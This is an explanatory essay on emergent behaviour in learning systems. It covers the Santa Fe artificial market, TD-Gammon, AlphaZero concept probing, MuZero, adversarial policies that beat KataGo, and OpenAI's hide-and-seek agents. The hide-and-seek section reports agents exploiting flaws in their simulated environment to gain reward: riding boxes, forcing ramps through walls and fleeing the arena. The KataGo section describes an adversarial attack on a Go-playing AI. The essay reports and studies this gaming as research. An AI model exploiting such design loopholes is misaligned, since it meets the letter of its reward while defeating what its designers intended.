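The spread of a feature through an evolving population is evidence that the feature is useful only if it spreads more than it would without selection. To test this, a researcher can run the same program with the same mutation, recombination and number of new rules, but choose parents and deletions at random. In such a control for the Santa Fe market, the original mutation operator would have moved the share of digits in the rules towards 50 per cent. The traders' rules had about a tenth of that share, so other parts of the program must have been removing digits. This is evidence against the idea that traders were accumulating useful signals.

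Arthur and colleagues had included a similar control. The two digits that never changed measured how often rules used worthless information, and the team said they would count technical trading as emergent only if rules used the technical digits significantly more often than these two. This test was sensible because a bias in mutation would affect both kinds of digit. But their graph of technical digits over time compares the fast market with the slow one, which differ in how much mutation they have had. The constant digits are also an imperfect control, because a rule that requires 0 where the market always shows 1 can never match, so it cannot compete in the usual way.

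Even with an unbiased operator, an experiment needs a control, because a population can change by chance alone, which biologists call genetic drift. When Ehrentreich removed the penalty for using digits, some traders ended up with technical digits in every possible position and others with none, and he found no sign that either outcome made a trader fitter. Anyone who examined only a trader from the first group might have thought it had discovered technical analysis. In his 2008 book *Agent-Based Modeling*, Ehrentreich argued that when selection is weak, evolution in a market cannot ensure that only the best trading rules survive. Technical trading could therefore persist without being profitable.

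Economists have used a related control to study auctions. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes how Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with twelve programs that made random offers. When the programs could trade at a loss, prices never settled. When Gode and Sunder barred unprofitable trades but changed nothing else, prices stayed near the theoretical equilibrium of 80 and moved closer to it during each trading period, somewhat as they did with people. The programs had no memory and learned nothing. Much of people's success in such auctions may therefore come from this budget constraint and the auction's rules, which makes it weak evidence of clever trading.

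### Exploratory models and predictions

Forrest and Mitchell explain that Holland valued exploratory models, which show how a mechanism could produce a kind of behaviour even if they make no detailed predictions. He did not expect a model like the Santa Fe market to forecast real share prices. A statistical model may describe booms and crashes accurately without explaining how millions of separate decisions to buy and sell produce them. The Santa Fe market showed that traders who learn separately could, in principle, produce crashes and clustered volatility even when the dividend had neither. Forrest and Mitchell add that many scientists disagree with Holland and consider a model useful only if it predicts accurately.

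Duffy objects more specifically to how researchers simulate economies. They often try to "grow" a phenomenon, such as an unequal distribution of wealth, from simple agents. He points out that they often choose the phenomenon after a casual look at the evidence and give their agents learning rules with no basis in how people behave. The economist Robert Lucas asked when, in general, models of adaptation would predict better than models of equilibrium, and suggested that experiments with people might help answer this. Duffy proposes putting people and programs in the same laboratory market and comparing both the prices they produce and the individual decisions they make, which would reveal when a learning rule gets prices right but individual decisions wrong.

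Arthur and colleagues suspected that volatility came in clusters in their simulated market because one trader's switch to a new rule changed the price, which caused others to switch too. If so, clustering should increase when traders react faster to recent errors, and it did when they tested this in the model. The result supports their explanation of the simulated market, but real traders may not behave this way.

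Such internal tests matter more for an exploratory model than for a predictive one, because an exploratory model is valuable only for the mechanism it identifies, while a forecaster can use a successful model without knowing why it works. Ehrentreich's correction therefore counts against the original account of technical trading even by Holland's standard, since mutation had produced the digits that were supposed to show what the traders had learned.

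## Backgammon, Go and chess programs trained by self-play

In the Santa Fe market, a forecasting rule that worked well could later fail because the other traders had changed. A program that learns a board game by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of itself, also faces a changing opponent. But the rules determine who wins, so the measure of success stays the same as the opponent gets stronger. Some of the strongest game-playing programs learned this way, and researchers have worked out some of what a few of them learned.

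### How TD-Gammon learned

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that taught itself backgammon. Two players roll dice and race their pieces, called checkers, in opposite directions along a track. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end of the board. Each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves per roll, which gives roughly 400 continuations. A program therefore cannot search far ahead and has to rely on judging positions.

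TD-Gammon's network takes a description of the board and estimates each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a "gammon", which counts double. To choose a move, the program scores the position that each legal move for the roll would produce, then plays the move with the best expected result. During training, the same network plays both sides.

After each move, the program corrects its previous estimate towards the new one by a temporal-difference update. If Y(t) is the estimate at step t and w stands for the network's adjustable numbers, or weights, the change is

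w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k),

where the sum runs over all the steps k so far and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at step k fastest. The constant λ determines how much of the correction reaches earlier estimates. If λ is 0.7, the estimate one step further back gets 70 per cent of the correction, and the one before that gets 49 per cent. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

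The network began with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. Tesauro found that in this early stage the network in effect gave each feature of the board a fixed value, and that it learned only later to make judgements that depended on context. For example, holding the seventh point from the end of the track is useful early in the game, as a block and a landing place, but becomes a liability once a player's other checkers are home.

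After 200,000 games against itself, a network that received only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features he had designed by hand. Tesauro then added those features to the network's input to make TD-Gammon 1.0, so the versions that challenged the best human players contained some human knowledge. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1, which had more training and looked slightly further ahead, lost by one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie.

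TD-Gammon did not have to learn what its moves would do, because the program already contained the rules. It learned a value function.

### The opening that experts gave up

For thirty years, nearly all backgammon experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot", moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This left the checker exposed but would lead to a strong position if the opponent didn't hit it. TD-Gammon rated it better to "split" the two checkers at the far end of the board, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

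Experts could check this with a rollout, in which a computer plays each option to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout that favoured splitting. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

TD-Gammon had performed the rollout itself, so any systematic mistake in how it played the resulting positions could have favoured one option. Tesauro acknowledges this concern but reports that even rollouts by weaker programs had proved reliable in most ordinary positions. A rollout is also better evidence than the network's own estimate, because each game ends in a real win or loss. Experts already knew they could split, so TD-Gammon contributed a different ranking of two familiar moves.

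The network could rank moves well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than many of the differences that matter between good moves. The positions a player can reach in one turn are very similar, so the network tends to misjudge them all by about the same amount. If two positions are really worth 0.20 and 0.15 points and the network overestimates both by 0.12, it still chooses the better one.

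Tesauro also thought that the dice had helped by forcing the program into positions it would not otherwise have reached. In a game without chance, a self-taught program may encounter only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that still works against itself. This had already happened to programs for checkers and Go. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair gave some support to the idea that backgammon suits self-play unusually well. Instead of using temporal-difference learning, they started with every weight at zero, repeatedly played the current champion against a slightly altered challenger, and adjusted the champion when the challenger won. This crude method still produced a competitive player.

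### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and learning from search

Go has no dice, and its positions are much harder to evaluate than those in backgammon. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can examine the most probable moves first, and a value network estimates who will win from a position. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, used one network with both outputs and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without using any human games.

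AlphaZero's search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, consists of many simulations. Each starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, taking at every position the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the move's probability from the policy output. The term n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took this move, N is the total for all moves from the position, and c is a constant. The search therefore tends to choose a move that has done well so far, or one that has a high policy probability but few earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages for all the moves that led there.

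In this example, a position has three legal moves, and the policy output strongly favours move A. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. To keep the arithmetic simple, c is 1, an untried move has a value of 0, and every simulation of a given move returns the same value.

| Move | Policy before the search | Value the search finds | Simulations, out of 800 | New target for the policy |
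|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.10 | 65 | 8.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.05 | 20 | 2.5% |
| C | 5% | 0.40 | 715 | 89.4% |

The first 28 simulations all go to A and B. The bonus for the untried move C grows with √N, and C overtakes both on the 29th simulation. C turns out to be worth 0.40, so it receives nearly all the remaining simulations, and the program will most likely play it.

When the game is over, the network trains on this position. Let z be the result, v the value output, p(a) the policy output and π(a) the share of simulations that went to each move. Training reduces

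(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a penalty on large weights. If the program won, v moves towards 1, while the policy for C moves from 5 per cent towards 89. The next search from a similar position will start with C as a favourite and can spend its simulations looking further ahead. Search thus improves on the network's first guess, and the network learns to guess what the search would have found.

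A single game gives little information about any one position, so this process needs an enormous number of games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes training runs in which the program ran 800 simulations before each move and the network trained for a million steps, with 4,096 positions per step. To vary the games, as dice do in backgammon, the program added random noise to the policy and chose the first thirty moves of each game partly by chance.

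AlphaZero plans with an exact model of the game, because its designers gave it the rules. (DeepMind's later program MuZero had to learn a model for itself.)

### Move 37

In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. It placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, which players generally considered too high for such a move. AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move exceptionally strong and uses it as the leading example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked.

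David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told reporters that the program had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. This figure came from what AlphaGo had learned about human games and did not measure how good the move was. AlphaGo played the move because its search and value estimates favoured it despite the low probability.

The forecast shows that AlphaGo had information about how unusual the move would look to people, but not that the move was new to AlphaGo. AlphaGo had played a vast number of games against itself and might have made similar moves in many of them. Someone would have to search those games to find out. AlphaZero would not even have such a forecast, because its policy output comes only from its own games. A low probability in that output would mean that AlphaZero's earlier searches had seldom chosen such a move, whether or not a human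 would play it.

Nobody wrote move 37 into the program, and experts did not foresee it, so it is unspecified in two of the three senses. The third sense does not apply, because the designers wanted the program to find moves of this kind.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In the 2022 journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of AlphaZero's network to look for human chess concepts. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores for mobility, threats or king safety, taken from the conventional chess program Stockfish 8. The team also wrote 116 of their own.

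For each concept, the researchers trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They did this at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in its training. As controls, they ran the same probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, and tried to predict random numbers. The probes were linear, so they could only add up weighted activity, and a penalty kept most of the weights at zero.

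For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about training step 32,000 and then improved quickly. From step 64,000 onwards, probes about halfway through the network accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to AlphaZero's value output, using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. By about step 128,000, the formula's weights were close to the piece values in chess manuals. King safety and mobility began to matter later than the piece count.

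Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He reported a similar order, in which play showed a grasp of what pieces are worth at step 32,000 and better judgement of attacks on the king after that.

The most relevant concept for an internal model was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. The probes detected this more accurately in deeper layers, so the network seems to compute some consequences of possible replies before any search. This is plausible because training pushes the policy output to match a search that looks ahead. But the concept concerns only one move, and the evidence is correlational. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show that the network uses a concept to choose moves. The probes also tested only concepts that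 people had already defined. The researchers also used a method that needs no such definitions, but most of the patterns it found in later layers remained unexplained.

AlphaZero developed concepts similar to those of human players, but its play followed a different progression. Almost all recorded games from before 1800 open with the same move, and players added alternatives over time. AlphaZero began with all twenty legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. By the end of training, its first move was as varied as an even choice among about seven moves, compared with between three and four for top players in the late twentieth century.

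Its preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two common replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability to one reply, and the remaining two gave nearly as much to the other. Someone who knew the training method perfectly still could not have predicted which reply a particular run would favour.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

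Probes for known concepts cannot find anything new to chess players. Schut and colleagues therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices. They took positions in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, a list of weights v with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

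v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. Such a direction may represent a concept that motivated the plan, or it may just fit that one position.

To separate the two cases, the team used each direction to find other positions where the same inequalities held. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They kept only concepts that this version lacked at first and could learn, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each direction better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games, using 17,184 positions of each kind. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

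In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of the opponent's king, which in one line made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but preparing such a sacrifice for a long-term advantage was unfamiliar.

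Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions according to the paper. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
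| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement might still be more than luck, but it is much less certain than it would be with an error of 0.12.

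The study also lacked a comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, a control the team had included when they taught the student network. Without it, the grandmasters may have learned only to look for the kind of slow, counterintuitive moves AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. "Absent from human play" means only that a sample of human games did not account for a direction in AlphaZero's network as well as AlphaZero's games did, so a strong player might still know the idea.

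A 2023 preprint of the study gives better evidence that AlphaZero uses directions of this kind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found directions for known strategic themes, such as vacating a square for another piece, and then strengthened them in the network's activity. The policy output solved more puzzles on the matching theme, and the gains were largest for the directions that identified their themes most accurately. This intervention goes beyond what probes can show, but it tested themes that people had already labelled, not the new concepts that the grandmasters studied.

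### How an amateur could beat KataGo

Tesauro's warning about games without dice also applied to programs far stronger than any he had seen. KataGo, a free Go program, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays better than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

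In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling those points. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and the adversary captures the whole ring. A human player of moderate strength would notice the danger in time.

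One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman Go programs. The weakness was therefore not specific to one program's weights.

More search did not remove this weakness either. Wang and colleagues improved their adversary until it could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. The search applies the rules exactly, but it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly all of them, the search averages the same mistake many times, and it finds the capture only if enough simulations happen to follow the right moves to the end. TD-Gammon could tolerate large errors because they were about equal for every move under consideration, whereas KataGo specifically overrates the moves that leave the ring undefended.

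KataGo gave the right answer for the groups that normally arise when strong programs play each other, but it evidently had no general representation of when a group is in danger. Those games seldom test large rings, because neither side tries to exploit them. The network's design may also contribute to the problem. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about one part of a large group has to pass along it layer by layer. One conjecture is that on a ring this information comes back round and the network counts the same empty points more than once, which would explain why ring-shaped groups in particular cause trouble.

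KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by adding positions from the attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A new adversary won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack as well. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

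The successful attacks still used rings, but with different shapes and different arrangements of stones inside them. These differences hardly affect the correct way to play, and people can deal with all of them easily. The extra training did reduce the attack's win rates to well below the original 97 per cent. But if KataGo had learned from the added positions what makes a ring vulnerable, a change of shape should not have mattered so much. It seems to have learned something closer to a list of dangerous examples, and its opponents could still find rings that were not on the list.

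## Tool use in simulated hide-and-seek

KataGo's developer and its attackers kept giving each other new problems to solve with each repair and each new attack. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), then at the company OpenAI, studied two teams of learning agents that did the same to each other. The agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps.

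### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward.

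From then on, each hider receives 1 per step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for going too far outside the arena. Moving or locking an object earns nothing in itself.

The agents receive the positions, velocities and sizes of whatever is in view, along with readings from 30 distance sensors, rather than images, so the designers had already divided the world into objects for them. The learning method is model-free. A policy network with a memory chooses the actions, and the same network plays both sides, as in self-play programs for board games.

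### Six stages

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to block the seekers' view by building a shelter. They pushed boxes together or against walls before the seekers could move, then locked the boxes in place. The seekers could not unlock them, but after another 75 million games they had learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million more games, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building, so that the seekers could not use them.

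The seekers could not move a locked ramp, but they could still climb it. After about 380 million games in total, they learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, step from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. In response, the hiders locked all the boxes as well as the ramps before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this last stage at 458 million games. The hiders' average reward still kept falling, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three 36 per cent more.

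Baker and colleagues call this sequence an autocurriculum, a series of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. The term comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates it with a one-player version of Go where the player only has to surround territory with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into a game that has occupied people for millennia. The shelters in hide-and-seek similarly changed which of the seekers' actions earned a reward, although the rules stayed the same.

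An autocurriculum can also cycle back to earlier strategies, as it might when two simulated fighter aircraft learn against each other. Hide-and-seek probably avoided this because each new defence included the old one. Hiders who locked the boxes still locked the ramps, so the seekers could not go back to dragging ramps. But the sequence did end, and Baker and colleagues doubt that this arena has a seventh stage. According to *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), an autocurriculum can in theory continue indefinitely, limited only by how many strategies the environment allows and how much the agents can learn.

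### The two unexpected stages

Baker and colleagues had expected locked ramps to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise them, but the last two did. OpenAI writes that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

Box riding worked because the designers had defined the "move" action as a force applied to the agent from outside, whether or not the agent was touching the ground, with no opposite push on any other object. An agent that grabbed the box beneath it could therefore move itself and take the box with it. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it along this way, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards.

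*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes box riding as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. The flaw was arguably in the design of the movement action, since the simulator applied the forces it was given. Other tricks did depend on the simulator's physics, as did those of the evolved programs that exploited faulty simulations. Some hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. In early versions the arena had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

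Nobody programmed or foresaw box riding, but it is less clear whether the designers wanted it. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting, while the paper lists it among the unwanted exploits that future environments should prevent. The seekers did find the hiders, as intended, but by a method that would fail with a real box. Locking the boxes is a more ordinary precaution, and anyone who had seen box riding could have predicted it.

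### Competition compared with curiosity

Researchers can also encourage exploration without an opponent by rewarding an agent for novelty. Baker and colleagues tried a simple version that counts the agent's visits to each state and gives a reward of 0.1/√N, where N is the count. The reward is 0.1 on the first visit to a state and 0.01 on the hundredth.

When the state included only the boxes' positions, the agent travelled widely and moved the boxes a lot. It moved them much less when the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, probably because new states had become too easy to find. The program divided each number into 30 ranges, so the two coordinates of one box have 900 combinations. Adding an angle and two components of velocity would give 30⁵, or about 24 million, and an agent can produce many of these by nudging a box without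 moving it far. A second method, designed for complex observations, did only slightly better.

Baker and colleagues conclude that competition needs less human guidance than curiosity, because curiosity worked well only when someone had chosen which features should count as new. However, the designers of hide-and-seek also guided their agents by choosing a game in which boxes and ramps are useful. Distance moved is also a crude measure, since an agent that pushes boxes around aimlessly can score higher than one that builds a shelter and stays in it. OpenAI's description of the curious agents' movements as seemingly undirected supports the comparison better than the distances do.

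### What the agents could reuse

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything general by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They replaced the last layer of the trained network and trained it further on each task, except in the counting test. They compared the results with those of networks first trained by curiosity and networks started from random weights.

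| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Report how many of six boxes moved left or right behind walls | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
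| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

The gains were small and came from three runs per test (six for the blueprint). The shelter result is the most revealing, because the agents had no advantage over a network with no prior experience of boxes, even though by the later stages they had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games.

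Baker and colleagues also tested copies of the network from each of the six stages. On "lock and return", performance rose with every stage, and the last copy did 20 per cent better than the first, so the agents' memory seems to have improved. On the two building tasks, a copy from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the later ones, so whatever helped with the blueprint task did not come from learning to build. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused ways of representing what they observed, but that their skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to carry over.

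For the counting test, the researchers froze the network and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the number of boxes from its memory. The probe worked extremely well on the first-stage network and worse on later ones. This does not show that the later networks had lost the information, because a probe can miss information that is present.

Within hide-and-seek, the agents coped well with unfamiliar situations. They had trained with at most three hiders and two ramps, and their reward declined only gradually with up to six hiders or four ramps. But the tests give little sign that the agents had a reusable model of objects. An agent that could use its knowledge of what happens when it pushes a box for any goal should have learned to surround a cylinder quickly. This evidence is indirect, because none of the tests measured whether an agent could predict the result of a push,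 and a model-free policy might contain such predictions without being able to use them for a new purpose.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist not involved in the research, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer results suggest these agents were much closer to fitting one niche.

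### How much a designer could have predicted

A designer who knew what boxes and ramps do could have worked out the first four stages from the rules. Predicting box riding was also possible in principle, but someone would have had to check in the program whether the movement force required contact with the ground.

Predicting whether training will find a possible strategy is much harder. In one set of tests, the standard system took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. It used 64,000 short segments of play for each update of the network. With 32,000, it needed about as many games, but with 16,000 or 8,000 it never reached that stage in the games allowed. The standard system also had a value network that received information about the whole arena during training, including objects hidden from the agents. Without this information, and with the same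 computing budget, the agents never got beyond using ramps.

The sequence also depended on the layout of the arena.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
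| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that randomisation helps. The results in the table suggest that the walls in particular matter, because fixing the team size and the boxes made no difference as long as the random walls remained. Walls add variety, but they also provide ready-made sides for a shelter, and the experiment does not separate these effects. In two of the arenas without walls, the lone hider ran away and used a box as a movable shield.

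In a variant where the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion time steps of training, the hiders learned to push the still-immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers call this completely surprising, although it follows quite directly from the rule that seekers cannot move at the start.

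In another variant, the hiders could eat food that kept reappearing at random places within a central square. They built a fort around the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when its sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. Someone who knew the rules could have foreseen both strategies but would have struggled to predict the size at which the agents would switch.

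### Later work

In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the hide-and-seek result with their own training system, up to five times faster than OpenAI's. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a simpler arena with four stages and obtained all four with half as many samples as ordinary self-play. Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, took part in both studies, so neither is a fully independent replication.

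Chen and colleagues saved time by starting many games from situations the agents had already reached, choosing those where the value estimates were changing quickly or disagreed. They explain the benefit with a game in which a player is rewarded only for winning n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row. With ten rounds, random play succeeds once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, attempts. If the agents practise the last round first and then work backwards, the experience they need grows in proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ.

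Other researchers adjust the environment along with the opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects layouts and opponents from which an agent still has much to learn. In a game of laser tag, it chose larger mazes at first. As the opponents improved, it switched to smaller mazes with many walls, where the players met more often. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses a model that can process video to monitor the agents and recommend the next interesting task.

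Competition alone does not ensure that agents will learn from one another. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents used tools made by others 90 per cent of the time, but there was little evidence that existing methods let them use social learning to do better on long, demanding tasks.

Racing real drones is one way to check whether competitive strategies depend on faults in a simulator. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded simulated drones only for winning, and the drones learned to overtake and block. These policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained without opponents and rewarded for progress along the course. They also worked to some degree against unfamiliar opponents.

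In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents based on a pretrained model. One hider prepares the arena, then one seeker searches it. Both see only generated images, act by writing short programs and keep written notes on what worked. The hiders were building shelters within about 20 games (round 4), and the seekers were using ramps within about 50 (round 10).

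Chi and colleagues caution that these figures are not a direct comparison of learning efficiency, because a pretrained model starts with information about tools and geometry, while OpenAI's agents started from random weights. The model's training data may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. The result shows that agents using a pretrained model can quickly apply ideas about shelters and ramps, but it is weak evidence that they can invent those ideas.

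## MuZero and Dreamer: planning with a learned model

The transfer tests left it unclear whether the hide-and-seek agents could predict what a push would do to a box. A designer can give an agent a model built to make such predictions. The agent can then try actions in the model instead of in the world, which is valuable when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. Zhu points out that real environments often provide neither cheap attempts that can be reset nor an accurate simulator.

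Sutton's maze agents stored their model in a table, and anticipatory classifier systems store theirs in condition-action-effect rules. Neither method works well for video games, where nearly every screen is new, so MuZero and Dreamer use neural networks instead. MuZero searches its model before each action, while Dreamer practices in its model and then acts without looking ahead.

### MuZero's three functions

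AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. The resulting program, MuZero, receives a list of legal moves only for the position it is actually in. It has three functions:

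s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations into a set of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f gives each possible action a probability and estimates the state's value. The superscript k in sᵏ counts imagined steps.

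Suppose MuZero is playing a video game and its search has already tried "move right" three times, with an average value of 1.72. The search picks "move right" again, then picks a jump it has not yet tried from the resulting hidden state. For the jump, g predicts a reward of 1 and a new hidden state, and f estimates that state's value as 2. With a discount of 0.9, the jump is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Moving right gave no reward itself, so its value in this simulation is 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, and its average rises to (3 × 1.72 + 2.52)/4 = 1.92. MuZero's search chooses among actions much as AlphaZero's does. It ran 50 simulations per search in Atari video games and 800 in board games.

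To train the functions, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, runs its model forward for five steps using the actions it really took, and reduces

Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖².

The three ℓ terms measure the errors in reward, value and policy. The symbol u is the real reward, and π is the share of the search's simulations that went to each action. The value target z is the result of the game in board games, or several real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows in Atari. The last term penalises large weights.

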